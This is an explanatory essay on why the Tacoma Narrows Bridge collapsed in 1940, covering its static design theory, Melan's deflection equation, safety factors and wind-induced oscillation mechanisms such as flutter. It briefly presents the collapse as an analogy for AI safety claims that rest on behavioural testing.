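# Aeroelastic flutter and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge: failures that accepted design theory left out, and what they imply for AI safety claims

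## The bridge, its collapse and the basic mechanics

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was a suspension bridge across a strait of Puget Sound, in the American state of Washington, with what was then the third-longest main span in the world. It opened to traffic on 1 July 1940 and fell into the water on 7 November, in a gale of about 42 miles per hour. The design met every accepted requirement and, according to STRUCTURE, a magazine for structural engineers, allowed for winds of 120 mph. The steady pressure of wind grows with the square of its speed, so the pressure on the bridge that day was about an eighth of what the design allowed for.

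Three engineers investigated the collapse for the federal government. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), they concluded that the materials and workmanship were of a high order and that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers of such bridges usually considered (conclusions reprinted in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*). The Washington State Department of Transportation (WSDOT) takes the same view in its history of the bridge, writing in *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* that the design "fully met the requirements of accepted theory at the time".

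That theory was macroscopic, meaning that it dealt in bulk quantities such as stiffness, load and pressure, without reference to microscopic parts such as atoms. The explanations that engineers have since offered for the collapse are macroscopic too, since they rely on bulk properties of the span. They differ a good deal, but STRUCTURE notes that all of them count the span's length, shallow depth, narrowness and light weight among the factors.

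People cite the bridge in debates about AI safety because developers judge AI systems largely by tests of outward behaviour, much as bridge engineers of the 1930s judged a design against a fixed set of loads. The worry is that a system could pass every accepted test and still fail under conditions the tests did not cover, in a way they could not represent.

### The structure

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs by vertical hangers from main cables, which run over towers to heavy anchorages on shore. At Tacoma the main span, between the towers, was 2,800 feet long, and each of the two side spans was 1,100 feet. The two cables hung 39 feet apart, which left room for two lanes and two sidewalks. Traffic surveys had shown too little demand for anything wider, according to WSDOT's *1940 Narrows Bridge*.

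A deck supported only by hangers would bend under every passing truck, so designers usually stiffen its edges with trusses or plate girders. A truss is an open frame of slim steel bars joined in triangles. A plate girder is a solid wall of steel that resists bending like a plank standing on its edge. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed trusses 25 feet deep for Tacoma, but the New York consultant Leon Moisseiff redesigned the bridge at much lower cost with plate girders 8 feet deep.

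Moisseiff had also consulted on the Golden Gate and Bronx-Whitestone bridges. WSDOT's figures for the three bridges show how much Tacoma Narrows differed from the other two.

| Bridge | Main span | Depth of truss or girder | Width | Depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 25 ft | 90 ft | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 11 ft | 74 ft | 1:209 | 1:31 |
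| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 ft | 8 ft | 39 ft | 1:350 | 1:72 |

The last of these ratios, 1 to 72, compares the width of the deck to the length of the main span, but writers sometimes mislabel it. One passage of WSDOT's *Lessons* calls it the "depth-to-width ratio", although an earlier passage on the same page labels it correctly. The deck's depth-to-width ratio was about 1 to 5, an unremarkable figure.

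### Loads, stiffness and vibration

Engineers call a load static when they can treat it as constant over time, like the weight of books on a shelf or a wind that pushes on a girder with the same force all day. A dynamic load changes quickly enough that the structure's movement matters, as when a child jumps on a bed.

Stiffness is the force needed to produce a given deflection. A plastic ruler bends easily when it lies flat and hardly at all when it stands on edge, because the bending stiffness of a solid strip grows with the cube of its depth. Under a static load F, a structure of stiffness k moves a distance x = F/k and stays there. A structure also has a separate stiffness against twisting, so a bridge deck that resists bending well may still twist easily.

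Once the structure moves, its inertia and its internal friction come into play, and the formula acquires two more terms:

m·x″ + c·x′ + k·x = F(t)

Here m is the mass, x′ and x″ are the speed and acceleration of the movement, c measures the friction, and F(t) is the force at time t. If nothing moves, the first two terms are zero and only the static formula is left. A designer who uses only F/k therefore cannot examine what the other two terms might do. The federal board's tenth conclusion, as reprinted in STRUCTURE, was that the usual criteria for rigidity against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

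A structure that is pushed and released swings at its own rate, called its natural frequency. With little friction, this is very nearly (1/2π)·√(k/m), where k is stiffness and m is mass, so the structure swings faster if it is stiffer and slower if it is heavier. After a bump, for example, a car's body bobs on its springs at its natural frequency, and it bobs more slowly with a heavy load in the back.

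Damping is the loss of vibration energy in each cycle, and the term with c in the equation represents it. Shock absorbers provide damping in a car, so a car with worn ones keeps bobbing long after a bump.

A long flexible object has many natural frequencies, and at each one it vibrates in a particular shape, called a mode of vibration. Two people who turn a skipping rope slowly get a single arc. If they turn it faster, they can get two arcs with a still point, called a node, in the middle. A bridge deck has vertical modes, in which both edges rise and fall together, and torsional (twisting) modes, in which one edge rises as the other falls. *Twin Views of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* (Fuller, Lang and Lang, 2000), a teachers' guide to the film of the disaster, suggests that schoolchildren act out the difference by waving both arms up and down for the vertical motion, then holding them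 out like aeroplane wings and tilting for the torsional motion.

### May to November 1940

Workmen finished the bridge's steel floor in the first week of May 1940, and from that week engineers saw vertical waves running along it. Some of the workmen chewed lemons to prevent seasickness, according to WSDOT's *"Galloping Gertie" collapses November 7, 1940*. The engineers contacted Moisseiff, who admitted that two of his other recent bridges, including the Bronx-Whitestone, moved in a similar way, though much less.

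The waves continued after the bridge opened. In the most common mode, the main span rose and fell as a single arc eight times a minute, moving at most 2 feet from crest to trough. The largest movement recorded before the day of the collapse was about 5 feet, in a mode with two nodes between the towers and a frequency of 12 cycles a minute. Drivers saw the car ahead sink out of sight and come up again. Fuller and colleagues, who give these figures, add that stronger winds favoured higher-frequency modes but had no clear effect on how far the deck moved. It sometimes moved several feet in a breeze of 3 or 4 mph and at other times stayed still in a wind of 35 mph. The stronger wind exerts roughly a hundred times as much pressure, so a static calculation would predict more movement in the stronger wind.

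The Washington Toll Bridge Authority, the state body that ran the bridge, tried three remedies:

- **Hydraulic buffers.** In May, engineers fitted four of them at the towers to act as shock absorbers. WSDOT reports no noticeable improvement, and by Fuller and colleagues' account the buffers stopped working soon after installation.
- **Diagonal ties at mid-span.** These ran between the main cables and the deck. WSDOT dates them to October, whereas Fuller and colleagues put them before the opening, and STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) mentions them together with the buffers of May. The vertical waves went on regardless, and the ropes slipped, as STRUCTURE notes in its technical review of the failure.
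- **Tie-down cables.** In October, steel cables about an inch and a half thick went in to hold the side spans down to anchors on land. They calmed the side spans and did nothing for the main span. The eastern one broke in a high wind on 1 November, and workmen began repairs at once.

The public heard that there was no danger. In September a Tacoma newspaper reported Eldridge's reasoning, which STRUCTURE's *Part 1* reproduces. The design let the main span rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so a bounce of 4 feet could put no strain on it that the design did not cover "with a large factor of safety". The argument compares one displacement with another and leaves out time. A deck that creeps through 10 feet between a cold day and a hot one has almost no speed and almost no acceleration. A deck that travels 4 feet several times a minute has both, and those are exactly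 the quantities that the static formula drops. (Eldridge was hardly a complacent man about this bridge; he had objected to the cheaper design from the start.)

By early November the authority had taken the advice of F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington who had been testing models of the bridge, and settled on a fourth remedy, curved steel deflectors for the sides of the deck. Officials were drafting the contract on the day the bridge fell.

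### The morning of 7 November

The wind that morning blew from the southwest, straight against the side of the deck. It measured 38 mph at 7:30 and 42 mph two hours later near the east end, though fishermen near the west end thought it was much stronger there. Fuller and colleagues write that the bridge had not been through such a wind before, but WSDOT reports that it stayed steady that autumn in storms of more than 50 mph. If WSDOT is right, wind speed alone cannot explain what happened next.

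Accounts of the early morning don't quite match either. Eldridge drove across at about 8:30 and found the main span moving less than on other days. An hour later Farquharson, who had come to film the bridge for his studies, judged the motion abnormal. By then the span was vibrating vertically in eight or nine segments, 36 to 38 times a minute, through about 3 feet.

At 10:03 the deck began to twist, which nobody had seen it do in four months of traffic. The change from vertical waves was abrupt, with no intermediate stage that Farquharson could make out, and the frequency dropped to 14 cycles a minute and later to 12. The two halves of the main span now tilted in opposite directions, with a node at mid-span. At about the same time, a clamp that held the diagonal ties to the north cable slipped. Engineers still disagree about what part the slip played.

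Within four minutes the deck was tilting by up to 45 degrees according to WSDOT, or about 35 degrees according to Fuller and colleagues. WSDOT also reports that one side rose 28 feet above the other, which is consistent with its 45-degree figure because the edges of a 39-foot deck at that angle differ in height by just under 28 feet.

Two vehicles were on the span, a delivery van and the car of Leonard Coatsworth, a newspaper editor. Everyone in them got off alive, though Coatsworth had to crawl part of the way. His daughter's dog stayed in the car. Farquharson walked out to fetch it, keeping near the centre line, where the deck moved least because the line was a node of the twisting motion. The dog bit him and would not come out, and it was the only one to die in the collapse.

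The deck withstood the twisting for about an hour. A large piece of concrete dropped out of the roadway at around 10:30. At one point the wind eased and the span steadied briefly, but then the twisting resumed. At 11:02 a 600-foot section of roadway tore free of its hangers, turned over and fell 195 feet into the Narrows. By 11:10 almost all of the rest of the main span had fallen too.

Most people know the collapse from film, and many of the copies in circulation run too fast. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, traced the error to the transfer from film to video. Farquharson had timed the last oscillations with a stopwatch at 12 a minute, but the videos show 18 a minute. Each oscillation takes five seconds and fills 80 frames of the original film, so the camera ran at 16 frames a second, the usual speed for silent film. The technicians who made the videos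 had assumed 24, the speed for sound film, which made the twisting look 50% faster. The footage of the deck falling needs no correction. Olson and colleagues measured the acceleration of the falling pieces, and it matches gravity only if that camera ran at 24 frames a second.

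## What the bridge's design method covered

A design method is the set of calculations and load assumptions a profession uses to decide whether a structure is acceptable. It can be described by the loads it takes into account, the responses it computes from those loads, and the failure modes (particular ways a structure can fail) it checks. For a bookshelf, the load is the weight of the books, the response is the sag of the board, and the failure modes are the board snapping and a bracket tearing out of the wall. Even if these calculations are correct, the bookshelf can still fail when a child climbs it, because they don't include that load.

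Designers of long suspension bridges in the 1930s considered the weight of the bridge, traffic, temperature changes and a steady side wind. From these loads they computed the tension in the cables, the bending of the deck and its sideways movement. They then checked that the steel could bear the stresses and that the deck would not move far enough to alarm drivers. Deflection theory, which linked the loads to these responses, explains why competent engineers accepted a girder 8 feet deep on a span of 2,800 feet.

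### How much of the load the deck carries

Designers had argued since the 1820s about how much a suspension bridge depends on the stiffness of its deck. Wang (2025), in *Existence, uniqueness, and approximability of solutions to the classical Melan equation*, traces the argument through three theories. In 1823 the French engineer Claude-Louis Navier assigned the whole load to the cables, so the deck could be as flexible as the builder liked. Bridges of that kind swung badly in the wind. In 1858 the Scottish engineer William Rankine treated the deck as a beam resting on its two ends and relied on its stiffness to limit the sag. Bridges that followed this "elastic theory" moved less in the wind, but long spans cost far too much, and experiments showed large errors in the theory's predicted deflections.

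Josef Melan, an Austrian engineer, published deflection theory in 1888. According to the theory, a load on the deck changes the cable's shape and tightens it, so the cable carries part of the load. A designer who accounts for this can use a less stiff deck. Moisseiff applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909 and was the first suspension bridge designed with it.

Designers sized Rankine's heavy trusses for traffic, but the trusses' stiffness also restrained the deck in the wind, a benefit nobody had calculated. Deflection theory gave designers a sound reason to remove stiffness that traffic did not require, but their calculations did not include the resulting loss of protection against wind.

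### Melan's equation

For the main span, Melan's equation is

EI·v″″ − (H + h)·v″ = p + h·y″

A prime here marks a rate of change along the span, rather than in time as in the earlier equation of motion. At a given point between the towers, v is how far the deck has sunk, v″ is the deck's curvature, and v″″ is the second derivative of that curvature along the span. The other symbols are as follows.

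- E is the stiffness of the steel as a material, and I depends on the shape of the deck's cross-section and is large for deep sections. Their product EI is the bending stiffness of the deck.
- p is the live load, meaning the traffic, per foot of span.
- H is the horizontal pull in the cables when they carry only the bridge's own weight, which engineers call the dead load and write as q per foot.
- h is the extra pull that the live load adds.
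- y is the shape of the cable before any traffic arrives. It is a parabola, with the same curvature everywhere, y″ = −q/H. (The minus sign appears because distances count as positive downward.)

With all the other terms moved to the left, the equation gives the traffic load p as the sum of three parts. The deck carries EI·v″″ by resisting bending. The tension already in the cable carries −H·v″, just as a tight clothesline pushes back against a finger although the rope itself has almost no stiffness. The tighter the line, the harder it pushes back. The extra tension h carries the rest, because a cable that hangs in a curve lifts its load when it tightens.

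In *Variational formulation of the Melan equation*, Gazzola, Wang and Pavani (2016) derive a slightly refined version of the equation from the bridge's energy. They add the energy needed to bend the deck and to stretch and reshape the cable, subtract the energy the loads lose as they sink, and use the total to find the shape at which the bridge is in equilibrium.

Solving the equation by hand was laborious, because h depends on v and v depends on h. A widely used formula sets h in proportion to the total area through which the deck has sunk:

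h = (E_c·A_c / L_c)·(q/H)·∫v dx

where E_c, A_c and L_c are the material stiffness, cross-section and length of the cable. An engineer guessed a value for h, solved for v, worked out h again from the result and repeated the process until the two values agreed. The formula comes from a textbook by Maurice Biot and Theodore von Kármán, who also sat on the federal board that investigated the collapse.

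For more than a century, engineers used such procedures without a proof that they converge to a single correct answer. Wang (2026), in *On the well-posedness and efficient approximation for the classical Melan equation*, offers a proof for ordinary traffic loads on bridges of common span, and a method that converges quickly. The lack of a proof played no part at Tacoma, because a better solution of the equation only gives a more accurate figure for the sag under a stationary load.

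### Why a long bridge could have a thin deck

Gazzola and colleagues also calculated the deflection of a bridge with a main span of 460 metres. A load of 30 kilonewtons (about 3 tonnes) per metre along the whole span pushed the deck down by 0.20 metres at most. The same load per metre on one half of the span pushed it down by 0.98 metres, so half the total weight produced nearly five times the deflection. The deck can sink under an even load only if the cable stretches, whereas a load on one half changes the cable's shape, so the deck sinks on that half and rises on the other.

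One-sided loads are therefore a fair test of what the deck contributes. Suppose that the deck takes up the shape v = A·sin(2πx/L), where x is the distance from one tower, L is the span and A is the greatest deflection. As much of the deck rises as sinks, so the extra tension h is practically zero and two terms remain:

deck: EI·(2π/L)⁴·A  cable: H·(2π/L)²·A

In the case Gazzola and colleagues studied, EI is 57 million kN·m² and H is 97,750 kN. For each metre of deflection, the deck resists with about 2 kN per metre of span and the cable with about 18 kN. Halving the deck's stiffness would therefore reduce the total resistance by only about 5%. The ratio of the cable term to the deck term is H·L²/(4π²·EI), so the deck provides a smaller share of the resistance as the span grows.

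At Tacoma the deck's share was smaller still. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) lists the steel plates and angles in each girder, which is enough to estimate EI. For each foot of deflection in the same S-shape, the two girders together resisted with roughly 1.5 pounds per foot of span. The cables' resistance came from their tension, which depended on the bridge's weight. The concrete roadway alone weighed about 1,700 pounds per foot, enough to bring the cables' resistance to about 36 pounds per foot. The deck thus supplied less than 4% of the total resistance, and the true share was lower because the weight of the steel also increased the cable tension.

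Moisseiff wrote that he "could reduce truss depth without adversely affecting bridge stiffness" (quoted in STRUCTURE). He was right about stiffness as he meant it, which was the whole bridge's resistance to a slowly applied vertical load.

### The extension to sideways wind

Designers had to consider sideways movement as well as vertical loads. According to WSDOT's account of the period, engineers valued stiffening trusses largely because they braced the cables and roadway against sideways movement. *Suspension Bridges Under the Action of Lateral Forces* (Moisseiff and Lienhard, 1933) extended deflection theory from vertical loads to this movement.

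When wind pushes the deck to one side, the hangers lean and pull it back towards the middle, more strongly if the deck is heavier. The hangers transfer part of the wind's force to the main cables, which carry it to the towers and anchorages, so the deck does not have to resist all of it by bending sideways as a beam. Moisseiff and Lienhard calculated that the cables could carry up to half of the wind load. A designer who accepted this result could make the deck narrower as well as shallower.

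Other engineers had a chance to object to the paper. Eleven of them discussed it in the same volume of the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Transactions*, in *Pratley on Lateral Forces on Suspension Bridges* (Pratley, Ellis and colleagues, 1933). One was Glenn Woodruff, later a member of the federal board. *A Generalized Deflection Theory for Suspension Bridges*, published in the *Transactions* a little later, extended the theory to bridges with any number of spans, with or without tie cables.

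Moisseiff and Lienhard added a direction of load and left the kind of load unchanged: they still treated the wind as static.

### From the 25-foot truss to the 8-foot girder

Eldridge's design had a main span of 2,600 feet and an estimated cost of $11 million. Moisseiff lengthened the main span by 200 feet, shortened the side spans and proposed that the stiffening trusses "may practically be omitted". The plate girders that replaced them saved a lot of steel, and he thought them simple, handsome and easy to maintain. The bridge cost $6.4 million, and the $4.6 million saving reflects all the differences between the two designs, not just the girders.

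He also made the cables flatter, which increased their tension for a given load, and the theory counted tension as stiffness. The tension in a cable carrying an even load is H = q·L²/(8f), where q is the load per foot, L is the span, and f is the sag, the vertical distance from the tower tops to the cable's lowest point. Eldridge's cables sagged 260 feet and Moisseiff's 232. For the same weight per foot, Moisseiff's longer, flatter cable had 30% more tension, but his deck was lighter, which offset some of that gain.

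Accounts differ on how the cheaper design won. Eldridge later wrote that Moisseiff and a partner firm had gone to the Public Works Administration, the federal agency that would pay for much of the bridge, and offered a design that could be built for no more than $7 million. The agency's head denied that it had favoured anyone.

Three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design for the state in August 1938. They reported that they had no time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening trusses but had full confidence in Moisseiff. The bridge's width, one seventy-second of its span, was unprecedented, but they told the state not to worry about it. They believed deflection theory had "proven beyond doubt" that stress did not limit how narrow a bridge could be. In their view, the only limit was how far the deck could drift in the wind without making drivers uncomfortable or afraid. They thought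 the span could safely be a good deal longer at the same width.

A fourth reviewer, who said he was not qualified to check a long suspension bridge, called the design technically sound apart from its narrowness and asked the state to consider widening it before awarding the contract. In the passages that STRUCTURE quotes, he worries about the bridge's unusual proportions but does not describe how a narrow bridge might fail. The Public Works Administration's field engineer later refused to sign for the finished bridge because he thought the design had faults, and his superiors overruled him.

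The trend that led to those proportions shows in the depth of successive decks. STRUCTURE supplies the depths for the three oldest bridges here.

| Bridge | Theory used | Depth of truss or girder | Depth to span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg (1903) | Elastic | 40 ft | 1:40 |
| Manhattan (1909) | Deflection | 25 ft | about 1:60 |
| George Washington (1931) | Deflection | almost none | – |
| Golden Gate (1937) | Deflection | 25 ft | 1:168 |
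| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | Deflection | 11 ft | 1:209 |
| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | Deflection | 8 ft | 1:350 |

(STRUCTURE also states that no bridge before Tacoma had gone beyond 1:84, which cannot be right if the figure for the Golden Gate is.)

The George Washington Bridge looks like the extreme case, and the reviewers cited it as a striking demonstration that a bridge could do without a stiffening truss. But it was far wider and heavier than Tacoma. By Cheruku's figures, the Golden Gate's main span weighed about 3.5 times as much per foot as Tacoma's. This difference mattered little in the theory, which compared dead load with live load. The reviewers calculated that the bridge's own weight accounted for six-sevenths of the tension in the cables, which was a reassuring proportion. A light bridge with two lanes of traffic can reach the same proportion as a heavy bridge with many lanes,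 but having fewer lanes does not make the wind on it any weaker.

### What the equation leaves out

Melan's equation has no time variable, so the deck's speed and acceleration do not appear in it, and the bridge's mass enters only as weight that tightens the cables. Its solution is the shape in which the deck comes to rest. An engineer can add a term for mass times acceleration and compute the deck's natural frequencies, but these only partly explain what happened at Tacoma.

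The method also omits the effect of the deck's motion on the air force. The designer fixes the load p in advance, and does the same with the steady pressure in Moisseiff and Lienhard's extension. But a deck that rises, falls or tilts changes the flow of air around it, which changes the force on the deck. If the changed force pushes in the direction the deck is already moving, the deck gains energy from the wind in every cycle. Modeling this requires an air force that depends on the deck's motion, which no choice of values for EI, H and p can produce.

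The equation also leaves out twisting. It has a single value of v at each point along the span, as though the deck were a line with no width, so it cannot describe a deck whose left edge is up while its right edge is down.

Melan also made some ordinary simplifications. *Thresholds for hanger slackening and cable shortening in the Melan equation* (2017) identifies two: the deck moves only a little, and the hangers do not stretch. The first assumption was far from true on 7 November, but the deck was already twisting by then, so an equation that allowed for large vertical movements and elastic hangers would not have helped engineers foresee the twisting.

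The designers lacked a theory, on the same macroscopic scale as Melan's, of how a moving deck and a steady wind act on each other. More knowledge of the steel would not have helped, since a theory of its atoms might have improved the value of E, and with it the computed sag, by only a fraction of a per cent. The missing theory had begun to enter bridge design by 1945. *Rigidity and Aerodynamic Stability of Suspension Bridges* (1945), published in *Transactions*, treats natural periods of oscillation, positive and negative damping, critical wind speeds and rates of growth as matters for the designer. WSDOT describes the later aerodynamic analysis as a supplement to deflection theory, and Wang notes that designers still use Melan's equation for preliminary work and to check computer models.

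### The wind of 7 November as a static load

On its own terms the method had no difficulty with the wind that destroyed the bridge. The pressure of a steady wind is ½ρU², where ρ is the density of air, about 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, and U is the wind speed. A wind of 42 mph is 18.8 metres per second, so

½ × 1.225 × 18.8² ≈ 216 pascals, or about 4.5 pounds per square foot.

Against the side of an 8-foot girder this comes to 36 pounds for each foot of span. The concrete roadway weighed nearly fifty times as much. (The actual force also depends on the shape of the deck, through a multiplier that stays roughly the same from one wind speed to another.)

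For the design wind of 120 mph, the same formula gives about 1,760 pascals, or 37 pounds per square foot.

These figures agree with the federal board's conclusion that the bridge could safely resist the usual static forces. The board also concluded that the federal agencies were entirely justified in trusting the design, given the consultants' experience and reputation. STRUCTURE magazine reprints both conclusions.

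The events of the day support the board's verdict on static strength, since the deck endured about an hour of violent twisting before the first large section fell. This evidence matters because the board's members might have wanted to spare a colleague and a method they had used themselves. Othmar Ammann had designed the George Washington and Bronx-Whitestone bridges by the same theory, and he had worked closely with Moisseiff. The board did acknowledge a gap in the profession's understanding, writing that nobody had realised that aerodynamic forces, which had wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges, could affect one of this size.

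### What a safety factor covers

A safety factor is the capacity of a structure divided by the demand the designer expects. A rope that breaks at 900 pounds and has to hold 300 has a safety factor of 3. If the bridge could only just withstand its design wind, its safety factor against the steady push of the wind on 7 November was about 8. Any margin within the design would make it higher.

Both halves of the ratio refer to a particular failure mode. Thomas Telford, who built a suspension bridge across the Menai Strait in Wales in the 1820s, tested his iron chains and allowed a factor of 1.5 against permanent stretching and 3 against breaking. Both factors applied only to the chains. According to *Suspension Bridges*, a history on engineering.com, these criteria were quite satisfactory, but Telford paid too little attention to how the light roadway would behave in strong winds.

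Nobody had computed how large a twisting motion to expect in the Tacoma deck or how large a motion it could survive, so the deck had no safety factor for twisting. An undefined factor is more dangerous than a low one, because a reviewer can see a low factor in the calculations and ask for a thicker girder. The usual ratio of capacity to demand would also have been hard to calculate, since the demand from an oscillation that feeds itself has no fixed size and can keep growing until something breaks. A more useful margin compares the wind speed at which the growth begins with the highest wind speed likely at the site.

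A large safety factor against one failure mode does not protect against another. Eldridge's reassurance in September 1940 relied on the assumption that what protected the bridge during slow movements with temperature would also protect it during a bounce several times a minute. If the builders had made the same girders from steel twice as strong, the factor against static wind would have risen considerably. But the deck would have started to twist just as easily, because stronger grades of steel are hardly any stiffer than weaker ones.

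## Resonance, vortex shedding, galloping and flutter: how wind makes structures oscillate

Wind makes structures oscillate in four main ways: forced resonance, vortex shedding, galloping and flutter. All four can produce a regular swing at or near one of the structure's natural frequencies, so they can look much the same on film. They differ in whether the wind would still exert an alternating force on the structure if it were clamped in place.

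In forced resonance and vortex shedding, an alternating force acts on a bridge even when it is clamped still, because gusts still strike it and eddies still form behind it. In galloping and flutter, the wind exerts only a steady push on a clamped structure, because the alternating part of the force comes from the structure's own motion. enDAQ's *Bridge Introduction* says, "The alternating force disappears when the motion disappears." Engineers call this kind of vibration self-excited.

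| Mechanism | Source of the alternating force | Does it act on a clamped structure? | Frequency of the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced resonance | Gusts or other outside pushes at regular intervals | Yes | That of the outside force |
| Vortex shedding | Eddies that leave alternate sides of the structure | Yes | Rises with wind speed, except during lock-in |
| Galloping | The structure's motion across the wind | No | Close to a natural frequency |
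| Flutter | Twisting, or bending and twisting together | No | Close to a natural frequency, or between two of them |

### Forced resonance

A loudspeaker can shatter a wine glass by playing the note at which the glass naturally rings. *Self-oscillation* (Jenkins, 2011) describes this as a popular classroom demonstration of forced resonance, in which an outside force repeats at an object's natural frequency.

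A force adds energy to a moving object when it pushes in the direction of motion, and removes energy when it pushes the other way. At resonance, an outside force with peak strength F₀ is in phase with the object's velocity and adds π·F₀·A of energy per cycle, where A is the amplitude of the swing. Damping removes π·c·ω·A² per cycle, where c is the damping coefficient and ω is 2π times the frequency. Doubling the amplitude doubles the energy gained but quadruples the energy lost, so the swing grows only until the two are equal, at A = F₀/(cω).

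Engineers usually express damping as a ratio, ζ (zeta). A structure with ζ = 1 has just enough damping to return to rest without swinging past it, and most large structures have far less. At resonance, the swing grows until it reaches 1/(2ζ) times the deflection that the same force would cause if it were static. With ζ = 0.5%, a plausible value for a steel suspension bridge, a force that would move the deck 1 centimetre if it were static can build up a swing of 1 metre.

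Resonance produces a very large oscillation only if the force stays within about 1% of the natural frequency for many cycles. Green and Unruh (2006), in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*, object to explanations that rely on gusts because the gusts would have to be extraordinarily regular to do this.

### Vortex shedding and lock-in

Even a steady wind can produce an alternating force. Air flowing past a blunt object cannot follow its sharp corners, so it breaks away from the surface and rolls up into eddies, or vortices. These leave from the top and bottom of the object in turn. The pressure inside a vortex is low, so the vortices pull the object alternately up and down.

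The frequency of the pull follows the Strouhal relation,

f = St·U/h

where U is the wind speed, h is the height of the object facing the wind, and St is a number that depends mainly on the object's shape. For a round wire St is about 0.2. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the flow past the Tacoma deck on a computer. With the deck held still they found St = 0.111, based on a height of 2.4 metres. In a wind of 18 metres per second (40 mph), this gives 0.111 × 18/2.4 ≈ 0.83 cycles per second. To shed vortices at 0.2 cycles per second, roughly the rate at which the deck later twisted, the wind would have to drop to about 4.3 metres per second, or 10 mph.

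Jenkins uses two stringed instruments to show how resonance with vortex shedding differs from self-excitation. When wind blows across an aeolian harp, a string rings loudly only if the shedding frequency is close to one of its natural frequencies. A bowed violin string is self-excited because its own motion controls the friction that drives it, so drawing the bow faster makes the note louder without changing its pitch.

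The Strouhal relation can break down once the structure moves. If the shedding frequency comes near a natural frequency, the vibration starts to control the timing of the vortices, which then shed at the structure's own frequency over a range of wind speeds. This effect, called lock-in, makes vortex shedding much more troublesome than ordinary resonance because it does not require one exact wind speed.

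Lock-in also makes the clamping test less clear-cut. The vortices would form even if the structure were still, but its motion changes their timing and strength, so the vibration partly drives itself. In Song and colleagues' simulation, the vertical waves grew exponentially at first, much as a self-excited vibration would.

Their growth then slowed, and the waves reached a limited size. One reason for such limits is that the force from the vortices does not keep increasing in proportion to the motion, so damping eventually removes energy as fast as the vortices add it, as in resonance. Once the structure moves through a distance comparable to its own height, the motion also disturbs the pattern of vortices, and they no longer leave at the right moments to add energy. If the wind speed moves out of the lock-in range, the shedding returns to the Strouhal frequency and the vibration dies down.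 Vibration from vortex shedding therefore tends to limit itself, though it can still crack steel through fatigue or frighten drivers.

### Galloping

When ice gives a round power line an irregular shape, a steady winter wind sometimes makes the line swing up and down by several feet. The engineer J. P. Den Hartog explained why in 1932. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, a short history of the field, notes that engineers have used Den Hartog's criterion for when this happens for about seventy years.

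Imagine the cable moving downwards at speed v through a horizontal wind of speed U. From the cable's point of view, the air now comes from slightly below, at an angle of about v/U. The change of angle alters the upward force on each metre of cable by

½ρU²h · (C_L′ + C_D) · v/U

where ρ is the density of air, C_D is the drag coefficient, and C_L′ is the rate at which the lift coefficient changes with the angle of the wind. If the sum in brackets is positive, the extra force points upwards, against the motion, and the wind damps the vibration. If the sum is negative, the extra force points downwards, along the motion. On the way back up the signs reverse, and the force again follows the motion. Den Hartog's criterion for galloping is therefore

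C_L′ + C_D < 0

An ice-coated cable or a square bar can meet this condition because its lift may fall steeply as the angle of the wind increases. The lift of an aircraft wing in normal flight increases with the angle, so the wing does not meet the condition.

The energy that the wind supplies in each cycle grows with the square of the cable's amplitude, and so does the energy lost to damping. Every disturbance therefore dies away if the loss is larger, but keeps growing if the gain is larger, as long as the formula holds. Engineers describe the wind in the second case as a source of negative damping. In the formula, this damping is proportional to U, so a shape that meets the criterion has a critical wind speed at which the negative damping cancels the structure's own damping.

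Den Hartog assumed that the air adjusts instantly to each new angle. An engineer can then find C_L′ and C_D by clamping a model at a series of angles and measuring the steady force at each. The instability can be predicted from the full set of these static tests, but not from a test at a single angle.

### Flutter of wings and of blunt decks

In flutter, the delay in the air's response matters, so static tests are no longer enough. Jenkins traces the basic idea to 1830, when the astronomer George Airy tried to explain how a steady breath keeps the vocal cords vibrating. Airy supposed that part of the force pulling a cord back to its resting position depends on where the cord was a moment earlier. As the cord passes through its resting position, this delayed part still pushes it away from the side it has just left, in the direction it is already moving.

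Classic flutter affects aircraft wings, which can bend up and down and twist at the same time. Tilting the front edge up increases the lift. If the wing tilts up while rising and down while falling, the change in lift always pushes it in the direction it is moving, so the wing takes energy from the air. If the tilt is instead greatest at the top and bottom of the swing, the energy gained and lost over each cycle cancels out.

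In still air, bending and twisting usually have different natural frequencies, so they drift in and out of step. As the airspeed rises, the air forces act like extra springs and bring the frequencies closer together. At the critical speed, the two motions share one frequency and are timed so that they draw energy from the air. Either motion alone may be stable. For example, a thin flat plate that can only twist about its centre line loses energy to the air at every wind speed.

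A blunt bridge deck can flutter by twisting alone. As the deck twists, its sharp windward edge sheds a large vortex in each half-cycle, and these vortices can reinforce the twist. They are caused by the deck's motion, unlike the vortices of the Strouhal relation, which form on a stationary deck at their own frequency.

Green and Unruh describe how the vortices supply energy, building on a model by the engineer Allan Larsen. When the windward edge rises through the level position, a vortex forms on top of the deck, just behind the windward girder. Its low pressure pulls that side of the deck up. The vortex then drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed.

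Suppose a vortex takes half a cycle to cross the deck. For the first quarter of the cycle it lies over the windward half, which is rising. It passes the centre line as the tilt reaches its maximum. For the next quarter it lies over the leeward half, which is now rising as the deck tilts back. The vortex therefore pulls the deck in the direction it is already moving throughout the crossing. Half a cycle after the first vortex formed, another forms underneath the deck and does the same, pulling down instead of up.

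If a vortex takes a full cycle to cross, its helpful and harmful pulls cancel exactly. If it takes slightly longer, it damps the motion. The critical case is a vortex that drifts at U/4 and covers the deck's width B in one period, 1/f, which requires

U/(fB) = 4

Engineers call U/(fB) the reduced wind speed. It is the time the deck takes to complete one oscillation divided by the time the air takes to cross the deck, so it has no units.

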